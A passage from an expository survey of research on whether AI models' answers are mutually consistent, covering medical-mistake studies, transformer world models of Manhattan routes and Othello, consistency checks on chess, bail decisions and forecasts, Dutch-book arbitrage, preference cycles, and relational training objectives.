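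They used a collection of 215 mistakes that AI systems had made in conversations with patients and that physicians had confirmed as mistakes. For each model, the collection records whether the model repeats each mistake in a similar conversation. Mancoridis and Hitzig grouped the mistakes under 49 medical concepts, such as asthma and triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care). A mistake with k of these labels counts as 1/k under each, so that it counts only once overall. They then fitted the equation

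log(Y / (1 − Y)) = β₀ + β₁A + β₂C,

where Y is the expected share of a concept's mistakes that the model repeats, A is its accuracy on ordinary medical exam questions about the concept, and C is its average corrected agreement on the 12 tests.

The estimate for β₂ is 1.116, so models with higher agreement repeated more of the mistakes, even after adjusting for exam accuracy. For example, if a model repeats 30% of the mistakes, the equation predicts about 35% for an equally accurate model whose agreement score is 0.2 higher. As expected, models with higher exam accuracy repeated fewer mistakes.

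The 440 data points make this evidence look stronger than it is. Each point pairs one model with one concept, and the association comes from differences between models. When Mancoridis and Hitzig compared concepts within the same model, β₂ fell to 0.147, which is indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.66). Higher agreement on asthma than on triage therefore doesn't predict that a model will repeat more of the asthma mistakes.

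The relevant sample size is therefore the number of models, which was probably nine. According to an appendix, the researchers dropped Gemini 3 Pro Preview from the medical analysis because its developer had withdrawn access, and nine models with 49 concepts make 441 pairs, almost exactly the number they report. Accounting for the correlation between results from the same model raises the p-value from below 0.000001 to 0.036. Even that value is uncertain, because the usual correction for correlated results is unreliable with so few models.

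The result also depends on which tests go into the agreement score. Without the test on incomplete reasoning, β₂ drops to 0.617 and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.236). Leaving out any one of three other tests also raises the p-value above the usual 0.05 threshold.

Mancoridis and Hitzig see a parallel between incomplete reasoning and the clinical mistakes, many of which are omissions. In one case, a patient with heart disease reported chest tightness and asked whether it was anxiety. The model replied that the symptoms fitted anxiety, then listed warning signs that would require emergency care. The physicians counted this as a mistake because the model should have put urgent safety instructions first. This standard is demanding but reasonable for a patient with heart disease.

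However, including that test strengthens the link between high scores and more mistakes. This is surprising, because a model scores high by recognising that its reasoning is incomplete, which ought to help it avoid omissions. Perhaps some models score low because they give full reasoning even when asked not to, and the same thoroughness protects their patients. Or the models with high scores may answer "yes" more readily. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

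Given the association across these nine models, someone choosing one for medical advice could not assume that the one with the highest agreement was the safest, since a model can approve its own mistakes. But the study can't show that making a model more consistent would make it repeat more mistakes, because the models also differ in other ways, such as their developers, their training and how cautiously they answer, and any of these could affect both scores. To test that, researchers would have to train one model to agree with itself more often and count its clinical mistakes before and after.

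## Route planning with valid turns but no coherent map

Each turn in a model's driving directions can be right or wrong by itself, but the turns it allows on different trips are consistent only if they all fit a single street map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the kind of network behind most large language models, on routes through Manhattan. Nearly every turn the models proposed was legal, but their routes implied streets that could not exist.

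### Routes without a map

The researchers started from records of taxi rides in early 2014. The records gave only the start and end of each ride, so the team generated the routes on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments, counting each direction of travel separately. Each training example lists a start, a destination, the moves as compass directions (such as "N, NE, E") and an end marker. One model learned from each of three sets:

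- *Shortest paths*: 2.9 million routes, each the shortest way between the two ends of a ride.
- *Noisy shortest paths*: 31 million routes that are shortest after a random lengthening of the streets, which imitates traffic.
- *Random walks*: 91 million routes that start anywhere and turn at random, with the place where they stop as the destination.

The models learned to predict the next item in a route without access to the map. A turn is valid if a street leaves the current intersection in that direction, and the end marker is valid only at the destination. On new trips, each model's most probable next item was valid almost 100% of the time, and 96% to 99% of complete routes were valid. The model trained on shortest paths found the shortest route on 97% of trips. A random direction would be valid only about 27% of the time, because an average intersection has about two exits among the eight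 compass directions.

### Two tests for a map

Vafa and colleagues treat the city as a *finite-state machine*, a set of states with rules for which moves each state allows and where those moves lead. Each state consists of the taxi's current intersection and its destination. The state does not include the taxi's earlier route, so that route should not affect which turns are allowed next.

On a five-by-five grid of street corners joined by two-way streets, the routes "east, north" and "north, east" from the southwest corner lead to the same place. Any continuation possible after one must therefore be possible after the other. The *compression test* checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two routes that end in the same state.

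In the middle row, the corner one block from the eastern edge and the corner two blocks from it both allow all four next turns. But the sequence "east, east" stays on the grid only from the second corner. The *distinction test* checks whether a model uses continuations like this one to tell different states apart. The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that such a continuation exists for any two states of a finite-state machine with no redundant states.

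A model that confused these two corners would still propose a legal next turn at both, so a test of single turns would miss the mistake. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) sorted 4,516 Manhattan intersections by their legal exits and got only 104 groups. A model that tracked only which group the taxi's intersection belonged to, and not which intersection it was, could still choose a legal turn every time. Vafa and colleagues give a more extreme example, a version of Connect-4 in which players fill a board with seven columns and 1,000 rows. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in over 99% of positions.

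The researchers count a turn as allowed if the model gives it a probability above 1%. For compression, they take a pair of routes, generate 30 continuations after one, and check whether the model also allows every turn of those continuations after the other. The pair fails if the model disallows any turn. For distinction, they report precision, the share of the model's distinguishing continuations that are also correct on the real map, and recall, the share of the real map's distinguishing continuations that the model reproduces.

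| Training routes | Valid next turn | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The random-walk model separated different states almost perfectly but treated routes to the same state differently in half of the tests. The other two models did badly on both measures.

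The compression test is strict, which makes the 50% look less alarming. If each of the 30 continuations had an independent 2.3% chance of failing, about half of the pairs would fail. The score also depends on the 1% threshold. At 10%, the random-walk model's compression falls to 16%. At 0.01%, it rises to 79%, while both distinction figures stay at 97% or higher. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) objects to such sensitive thresholds and instead searches for sequences that make a model fail.

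The two shortest-path models fail at every threshold tested, and their distinction scores never exceed 48%. Their low recall may be partly due to the training routes, since a model trained only on efficient routes would be expected to give a legal but roundabout turn a probability below 1%. This explanation is weaker for compression, because the shortest way onward does not depend on how the taxi arrived.

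### The reconstructed map and the detours

The researchers also drew the map that each model's routes implied. They gave a program the locations of the intersections and the model's routes for 6,400 random pairs of start and destination. The program used real streets wherever it could. When a route included an illegal turn, it added the false street that made the most of the following turns valid. Even for the random-walk model, the resulting map had streets labelled "northwest" that headed east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above other streets. For comparison, the researchers took a set of correct routes and added random errors to the same number of routes as the model had got wrong. The map drawn from these was much closer to the real one, so the model's mistakes were not just random slips.

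They then forced the models off course. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's predicted turn with the legal turn it had given the lowest probability, while ensuring the taxi could still reach its destination. The table shows the share of trips with a valid route.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
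| Shortest paths | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

Routes in the shortest-path set average about 38 turns. If 1% of turns are detours, about 68% of trips that long have none, and the model completed 66% of its trips. It therefore seems to have recovered from hardly any detours, although it may have recovered from a few, given the sampling error of five percentage points. The random-walk model was trained on wandering taxi routes, and it handled detours well until they replaced most of its choices.

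### Othello and seating puzzles

Training on sequences can produce nearly coherent behaviour. Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on two existing transformers that play the board game Othello. The compression test applies because different orders of moves can lead to the same position. A model trained on championship games scored 0% on compression, with 65% precision and 27% recall on distinction. A model trained on computer-generated games scored 98%, 99% and 100% on the same measures. When the researchers replaced half of its moves with the legal moves it ranked lowest, it still completed 97% of games without an illegal move. The championship model completed only 1% of games this way when they replaced a tenth of its moves.

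In both settings, the more varied training data produced the more coherent model. The random walks were also by far the largest set of routes, so the taxi results alone can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. But the noisy shortest paths contained 14 times as much text as the plain ones and gave hardly any improvement, which suggests that quantity alone has little effect.

*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports another positive result, for a transformer that writes out its intermediate steps. The paper applies compression and distinction to the neurons active at each step and concludes that the network recovered the correct finite-state machine.

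The third setting in the 2024 study was a puzzle about seating three people in three seats, which the researchers gave to eight large language models. A state is the set of seating arrangements that the statements so far leave open. If two lists of statements leave the same arrangements open, a further statement is either possible after both or impossible after both. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements fixed the whole arrangement, but it passed the compression test only 21% of the time. In the other 79%, it contradicted itself by accepting at least one of up to five further statements after one list and rejecting it after an equivalent list. If each test used five independent statements, a 21% pass rate would mean that GPT-4 gave matching verdicts on about 73% of statements. According to the paper's text, every model scored 40% or below on compression, but its table lists 53%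 for Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 110B. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

### A good map and a lost taxi

Beckmann and colleagues object that the random-walk model does contain a faithful map and that its errors come mostly from losing track of the taxi's position on it. They found a characteristic pattern of activity in the network for each intersection. For 99.6% of intersections, these patterns identified the taxi's location with at least 90% accuracy. The network also uses these patterns to choose turns. When the researchers replaced the pattern for the taxi's location with the pattern for another intersection, the model chose the turn that led to the destination from that other intersection in 93% of 200 cases. They could also use the network's activity during a ride to predict where a legal turn would lead, with 89.2% accuracy.

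They attribute the errors to overlap among the patterns for thousands of intersections. On a long trip, when the destination is still far away, the signal for the true location weakens, and the pattern for another intersection can become stronger. The model may then choose a turn that is legal at that other intersection but illegal where the taxi is. Moments when the taxi had made at least 60 turns and had at least 20 left made up 0.1% of training and 5.4% of their test trips, but accounted for 57.4% of the illegal turns.

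This account suggests another explanation for the strange map. If the network has the wrong position for the taxi, the false street that best fits the following turns will tend to run from the taxi's true location to the mistaken one. The drawing program would then produce flyovers even if the network's own map had none. The comparison with random errors does not rule this out, because errors caused by a mistaken position are different in kind from random ones.

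The network may also fail the compression test because it loses track of its position during the continuation, rather than because it confuses positions at the start. In 146 pairs of routes, the network's activity identified the right shared intersection every time, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. Beckmann and colleagues also lowered the compression score from 98% to 17% by moving the destination farther away while keeping the routes the same.

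However, losing track of the position may not fully explain the failures. Strengthening the signal for the correct intersection after every move raised compression from 52% to 69% and the share of successful trips with detours from 63% to 72%. That removed about a third of the compression failures and a quarter of the detour failures. The rest may remain because the correction was imperfect or because the network has other faults.

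The objection also doesn't apply to the models trained on shortest and noisy shortest paths, so the original conclusion about them still holds. In these models, the patterns reached 90% accuracy for only 13% and 17% of intersections, respectively, and predictions of where a turn leads were right 24% and 12% of the time.

The dispute over the random-walk model is partly about what counts as having a map. Vafa and colleagues require a model to allow exactly the routes that the real streets allow, and this model does not. A network can fail that requirement while storing the streets almost correctly. This difference affects how to fix the network, since one that tracks its position poorly may need training on long trips more than better information about the streets.

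More training helps. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained a transformer on the same random walks six times instead of once. It scored 65% on compression and completed 85% of trips when random legal turns replaced 75% of its choices, compared with 50% and 74% in the original study. Adding a penalty for failing to predict its own next internal state raised the figures to 71% and 95%. Another method, which trains on several future moves at once, scored only 32% on compression but completed 87% of the trips, so a model with a low compression score can still handle detours well.

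### From orbits to forces

Someone who understands the structure behind some data can use it on a new problem. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with a transformer trained on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to

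m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, a program searched for the formula that best fitted the model's predictions. It found five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out the distance altogether. A comparison model that received the true masses and positions led to Newton's law every time.

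Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer relies on separate rules of thumb for different tasks and data. The model did not apply Newton's law, but the five formulas are weaker evidence of separate rules than they look, because a program that must fit a formula to poor predictions may return a different formula for each sample even if the model follows no law.

They also trained Othello models to reconstruct the board from a list of moves. Even when the reconstruction was wrong, it often allowed exactly the same next moves as the true board. The models seem to have kept only as much of the board as they needed to choose a legal move. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping in the taxi model, where intersections with the same exits have similar patterns. They see this as an advantage, because if the network confuses two such intersections, its next turn is still legal and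 it has time to recover.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the failure with orbits on the set-up. The 2025 study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol, so the network had to learn which intervals were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and a network without accurate distances cannot compute a force that depends on them. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers for the positions and added noise to the training inputs. With a long history of positions, their transformer fitted an ellipse to the orbit, as Kepler did. When they limited it to the most recent positions, it represented Newtonian forces.

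The same kind of network can therefore learn different structures from the same orbits. But these orbits were simpler than the 2025 ones, with one planet and a fixed strength of gravity, so the network didn't have to work out any masses. Limiting the history also gave the network part of the answer, because in Newton's physics a planet's last two positions are enough to predict the next one when the time steps are short.

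## Judgments without an answer key

Vafa and colleagues could check a model's routes against the real street map. Many important questions can't be checked this way. Nobody yet knows who will win the 2028 US presidential election, and people may never agree on whether euthanasia is morally acceptable. A tester can still ask related questions and see whether the answers contradict each other, since a contradiction means at least one answer is wrong, even if nobody can say which.

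*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) argues that consistency checks will matter more as AI systems improve. If a system is better than any person at a task, people can't mark its answers, but they may still notice when two answers conflict. The researchers looked for such conflicts in chess, court decisions and forecasts.

### Chess positions

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that plays better than any human. For each position, it estimates the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. People can see that Leela wins its games, but they usually can't tell whether a particular estimate is right. Fluri and colleagues therefore compared its estimates for positions that should have the same value:

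- *Swapped sides*: White takes over Black's position and Black takes over White's.
- *Turned boards*: Only pawns and castling depend on the direction of the board, so without them, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing.
- *Forced moves*: If a player has only one legal move, making it can't change the expected result.
- *Recommended moves*: Leela's estimate assumes the best play from both sides, so making the move it considers best should hardly change the estimate.

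| Check | Positions | Estimates differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Turned boards | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |

Large failures are rare, but some are serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate for Black fell to 0%, because White could now force checkmate. A system can therefore be stronger than any human player and still make a mistake that a beginner could spot by comparing two of its estimates.

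The rate for turned boards is high partly because the researchers turned each board in seven ways and recorded the largest difference. They also generated these positions at random, since the check requires positions without pawns, which master games rarely reach. Swapping sides can be tested on any position, and Leela almost always passed that check.

Letting Leela search eight times as many continuations reduced failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. But a program that looked for failures found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling did. A low failure rate on ordinary positions therefore doesn't protect a system from someone looking for its mistakes.

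### Court decisions

For court decisions, Fluri and colleagues used the rule that a worse criminal record should never make a judge more willing to grant bail. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 real suspects, along with versions that had more or fewer earlier crimes, or a more or less serious charge. For 78 suspects (5%), the model denied bail on the real record but granted it on a worse one.

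This 5% is a global violation rate, measured over all cases. The model could break the rule in this way only if it had first denied bail, so the rate among cases where it denied bail is higher, unless it denied bail to everyone.

They also tested a BERT model that predicts whether a case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact in a case changed the prediction only when the model had been close to undecided. Rewording the fact the model weighted most heavily had a much larger effect. It changed half of the "no violation" predictions to "violation", but only 7% of the "violation" predictions to "no violation".

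### Forecasts and the rules of probability

A forecast is a probability, so the rules of probability supply the consistency rules. Fluri and colleagues tested four. An event and its negation must have probabilities that add up to 100%. Rewording a question must not change the forecast. Some quantities can move in only one direction, such as the number of people who have ever climbed Mount Everest. The last rule is Bayes' rule,

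P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A),

which holds because both sides equal the probability that A and B both happen.

The table shows how often the models broke each rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Event and negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| One direction only | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

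GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5-turbo on everything except Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues suggest that more complex rules may keep exposing mistakes as models improve. However, their scale makes Bayes' rule look harder than it is. For this rule they take the square root of the difference between the two sides, so a difference of just over 4 percentage points gives a score above 0.2. For an event and its negation, the two probabilities must sum to more than 20 points above or below 100% to score that high.

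The researchers asked the identical question several times and found that random variation accounted for less than 20% of the large differences between rewordings.

They also told GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each question and answer both. Its failures on negation fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but failures on rewording rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and on Bayes' rule from 58.8% to 68.6%. Each increase amounts to five more failures and may be chance, but there is no sign that the improvement on negation carried over to the other rules.

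### Bets that the model must lose

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures inconsistency by how much money a trader could make from it. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 60% and its negation 55%. If the model treats these numbers as fair prices, it will pay 60 cents for a ticket that is worth $1 if the event happens, and 55 cents for a ticket that is worth $1 if it doesn't. A trader who sells the model both tickets collects $1.15 and has to pay out only $1, so the trader makes 15 cents whether or not the event happens.

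| Trader's profit | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on the event, sold for 60 cents | −40 cents | +60 cents |
| Ticket on the negation, sold for 55 cents | +55 cents | −45 cents |
| Total | +15 cents | +15 cents |

The model has paid $1.15 for two tickets that are together worth exactly $1, so it loses 15 cents whatever happens. If its probabilities added up to less than 100%, the trader would buy both tickets from it instead. The trader's guaranteed profit is called *arbitrage*, and a set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a *Dutch book*.

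Paleka and colleagues use a market with different payments. A trader who moves the price of an event from p₀ to p receives log p − log p₀ if the event happens and log(1 − p) − log(1 − p₀) if it doesn't. If the model gives an event the probability a and its negation b, the largest profit the trader can guarantee is

V = −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

For 60% and 55%, V is about 0.023. The trader achieves this by moving the two prices to about 52.6% and 47.4%, which add up to 100%. Paleka and colleagues count a violation when V is at least 0.01, roughly the value for 50% and 60%. An error of the same size gives a larger V near 0% and 100%. Probabilities of 89% and 1% miss a total of 100% by ten points, as 50% and 60% do, but their V is about 0.057.

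By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, broke the negation rule in 58% of pairs based on questions from forecasting websites. It also gave clearly different forecasts for 56% of the reworded questions.

### Does consistency predict accuracy?

A forecaster that always says 50% never breaks the negation or rewording rules, but its forecasts are useless. Paleka and colleagues therefore compared consistency with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25.

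Across several language models and ways of prompting them, the more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. For all ten rules together, the correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.62 or 0.85 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 or 0.66 on questions generated from news articles, depending on how the researchers measured violations. A rule about conditional probabilities had the strongest correlations, from 0.69 to 0.92. The negation rule had correlations of 0.60 and 0.67 on the forecasting-site questions but −0.36 and −0.13 on the news questions, so consistency on a single simple rule can be a poor guide to accuracy.

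More capable models may simply be both more consistent and better at forecasting. The models' error rates on the MMLU exam also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions. Consistency predicted Brier scores somewhat better than the exam did, but with so few forecasters the difference could be due to chance.

When Paleka and colleagues corrected a model's forecasts to remove the arbitrage, its accuracy did not reliably improve. The example of 60% and 55% shows why. Changing the forecasts to 52.6% and 47.4% improves their combined logarithmic score by 0.023 whether or not the event happens. But if it does happen, the original 60% was a better forecast than 52.6%, and the whole improvement comes from the question about the negation. Someone who cares only about the original question may therefore gain nothing.

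Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probabilities of 14 overlapping ranges of a stock's next-day return, each in a separate conversation. They then calculated the largest profit that a trader could guarantee. One model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33%, but gave the two combined 81.67%. A trader could buy tickets on the two narrow ranges and sell one on the wide range, for a guaranteed profit of 3.3 cents on three $1 tickets, or about 1.1 cents per dollar. By the same measure, the pair of 60% and 55% yields 7.5 cents per dollar.

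The average profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' ranking by consistency was close to their ranking by Brier score (rank correlation 0.91). Some of this agreement may come from memorization, because several of the models were trained on data from after the forecast dates. A model that had memorized what a stock did would be both accurate and consistent. Consistency also depended on the prompt. Adding a news headline about the company made gpt-oss-120b less consistent, and irrelevant details could increase the guaranteed profit about tenfold.

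Newer forecasting systems still contradict themselves. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1 with web search to answer each question and a group of related ones. They then trained a smaller model to read all the forecasts in a group, and the reasoning behind them, and produce new forecasts. The table compares this method with other ways of correcting the forecasts.

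| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of "must add up to 100%" |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten forecasts per question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Adjusting the numbers to be consistent | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without this training | +4.0% | −100% |

The two methods that removed every violation barely improved accuracy or made it worse. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasoning from their trained model, its improvement in Brier score shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. A contradiction seems most useful as a reason to recheck the evidence, since the numbers alone don't show which forecast to change.

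Improving accuracy can also improve consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites an experiment in which training a model on the outcomes of events it had forecast reduced arbitrage, although the training did not reward consistency. Models may also be getting better at following simple rules. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on two checks, but those checks compare only the possible outcomes of a single event.

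### Questions about values

Unlike a forecast, a moral opinion may never turn out right or wrong. For *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) collected about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, from Thanksgiving to euthanasia. They compared a model's answers across rewordings of one question, different questions on one topic, multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and four languages.

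For each topic, they measured how far the probabilities of "supports" and "opposes" moved from one question to another. With two possible answers, the score runs from 0 for no change to about 0.46 for a complete switch. The table shows scores across questions on the same American topics.

| | Average | Most consistent topic | Least consistent topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.29 | 0 | 0.44 |
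| Llama 3, fine-tuned | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3, base model | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

A *base model* is trained only to predict the next token, and a *fine-tuned model* is trained further to act as an assistant. Large models of both kinds were about as consistent as people or more so. But fine-tuned models were generally less consistent than base models, especially across questions on the same topic. When questions were reworded, however, the fine-tuned version of Llama 3 was more consistent than the base version.

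The fine-tuned models, like the people, were less consistent on controversial topics. Fine-tuned Llama 3 scored about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights, while its base model scored about 0.2 and 0.1. The fine-tuned model was more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones.

Part of the gap between people, base models and fine-tuned models may come from how inconsistency was scored. Moore and colleagues recorded each person's answer as a probability of 100%, so any change of mind counted in full. A model that moves from 55% "supports" to 45% gets an inconsistency score near zero, even though its most likely answer has changed. If base models are less certain than fine-tuned ones, they will look more consistent even if their views are no steadier. Comparing only each model's most likely answers would test this.

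### Cycles in preferences

Choices can also contradict one another. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has a *preference cycle*. If they start with C, a trader can charge them a small fee to swap it for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. They then have C again and have paid three fees.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They drew sets of three outcomes and counted how often the choices formed a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in 25% of sets, because two of the eight possible combinations of choices are cycles. For the largest models, the rate was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models develop value systems in a meaningful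 sense as they grow.

Those models only stated what they would prefer. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the one they chose. More capable models had fewer cycles. The correlation between capability and number of cycles was −0.67 when the tasks were questions from Quora. But some models tended to pick the first option regardless of what it was, and others the second. Without the models that did this most, the correlation was −0.60 for the Quora questions, and for professional tasks it was −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero.

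Wang and colleagues reply that choosing by position is also incoherent, whatever its cause. That is a fair point about cycles, but if more capable models have fewer cycles because they favour a particular position less, the trend is weak evidence about whether their values are stronger or better organised.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, doubt that a model has a single ranking. They asked seven open models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of atoms. In one dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit, gpt-oss-20b chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete.

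Random variation around one ranking can produce an occasional cycle, so they tested for a pattern that it can't explain. Suppose a model chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. If it has one ranking with independent noise, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. In nearly every combination of model and task, the models fell short of this minimum more often than chance would explain, even with the same prompt and the same order of options. A shortfall isn't always a cycle, since a model that chooses A over C 60% of the time still prefers A.

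Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model switches between several rankings, each of them consistent. Suppose it uses three rankings equally often:

- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

Suppose a model answers each question using one of three rankings, chosen at random with equal probability: A-B-C, B-C-A or C-A-B. It then prefers A to B two thirds of the time, B to C two thirds of the time and C to A two thirds of the time. Its overall preferences form a cycle even though each ranking is consistent. For most combinations of models and tasks, a mixture of up to five rankings predicted unseen choices at least as well as a single ranking did.

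The rankings don't necessarily represent values, because the same pattern appeared on factual questions. For one DeepSeek model, two inferred rankings of 50 American cities by population put Denver third, while the main one put it 41st. The inferred rankings also may not correspond to anything inside the model. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they lack independent evidence for the rankings and that errors shared between comparisons could produce a similar pattern.

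Others question whether these tests measure a property of the model. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, examined surveys that assign cultural values to language models and found that the survey results need much stronger checks against changes in survey design. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that models' decisions fall short of rational choice when compared with their stated beliefs.

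These results are partly compatible. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over repeated choices and both orders of the options, which removes much of the variation that the sceptics study. The low rate of cycles they found is good evidence that large models have stable average tendencies, but weaker evidence that a single system of values produces each choice.

### When answers may differ

Some differences between answers are legitimate, for example when the wording of a question is ambiguous, and a test that doesn't allow for them will count them as contradictions. Fluri and colleagues treat a question about whether Cavendish bananas will fall below half of world banana exports "by 2035" as the same as one about "before 2035". A forecaster who takes "by 2035" to include that year could reasonably give it a slightly higher probability. This might justify a difference of one or two percentage points,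 but not 20, so counting only differences above a threshold as violations removes most of the problem.

Moral questions are harder to reword without changing their meaning. Moore and colleagues discarded a pair that asked whether offering undocumented immigrants a route to citizenship is the government's responsibility and whether the government should provide one. A person can favour the policy without thinking that the government has a duty to adopt it. Answers to different questions on the same topic can differ even more without contradicting each other. Someone can consider euthanasia morally wrong and still want it to be legal, so the topic scores in the table above are not violation rates.

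Context can also change the right answer. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares the principles that models state with their choices in detailed scenarios. A model may state that sacrificing one person to save five is acceptable, then refuse when two must be sacrificed. This is a contradiction only if the principle also covers the second case. Testers therefore have to decide beforehand which details should matter and how. A longer criminal record may count against granting bail, but not in favor of it. Swapping the men and women in the self-driving car dilemma should make no difference, and neither should the asker's opinion in the donut question.

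A system's forecasts on related questions may conflict because it used different evidence for each. If it searches the web separately for two questions, it might find a new poll for one and miss it for the other. Each forecast could then be reasonable given what the system had read, but anyone relying on both would have probabilities that can't both be right, so the system should compare its evidence before answering. A forecast can also affect the outcome it predicts, for instance if a warning about a bank leads customers to withdraw their money. Fluri and colleagues note that their checks don't allow for this effect.

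Finally, whether inconsistency is a flaw depends on the model's purpose. Moore and colleagues point out that a model that plays the users of a simulated social network should give varied answers, because real users disagree. Chawla and colleagues found such disagreement in human choices about the runaway car. The largest group of choices, 59%, favoured saving children and pregnant women, while another 26% favoured people of high status, such as doctors and executives. A model that reproduced this mixture would represent the public better than one with a single ranking. But a person who asks it for advice sees only one answer and cannot tell that the next might follow a different ranking.

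## Why training on single answers leaves contradictions

Contradictions appear in small networks that label captions and in large language models that forecast elections. Developers trained nearly all of these networks on one answer at a time, but that can't fully explain the contradictions, because a network that learned every answer correctly would never contradict itself. Something must also keep networks from learning all the answers, or from making their remaining errors consistent with one another.

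### An objective with no term for agreement

Pres and colleagues write ordinary training on sample answers as a search for the parameters θ that maximise

Σ log p_θ(y | x),

where x is a question, y is its sample answer and the sum runs over all the training examples. When developers train with scores instead, they maximise the average score of the model's answer to each question, again summed over questions. Either way, each term concerns a single question.

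Relational training adds a *consistency function* φ, which takes several questions together with the model's answers to them. It might return 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they are not. In one version, training maximises

Σ log p_θ(y | x) + λ × (average value of φ over the model's answers),

where λ sets how much consistency counts.

The two bird questions show what the extra term does. Suppose two photographs each show one bird, so the right answer to "How many birds?" is "1" and the right answer to "Is there 1 bird?" is "yes." The table gives the probabilities that two imaginary networks assign to these answers.

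| | Photograph 1: count, yes/no | Photograph 2: count, yes/no | Sum of logarithms | Chance of a contradiction per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 90%, 90% | 10%, 10% | −4.82 | 18% |
| Network B | 90%, 10% | 90%, 10% | −4.82 | 82% |

The two networks score equally well under ordinary training. Network A is usually wrong about the second photograph, but its two answers tend to be wrong together. Network B is usually right about the count and wrong about the yes/no question, so it contradicts itself most of the time. The average value of φ is −0.18 for A and −0.82 for B, so A scores better under relational training.

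But φ doesn't depend on which answer is true. For network B, lowering the probability of the right count by one point improves φ exactly as much as raising the probability of the right "yes" by one point. Only the ordinary terms, which contain the sample answers, push the network toward the true pair.

### Whether enough accuracy would solve the problem

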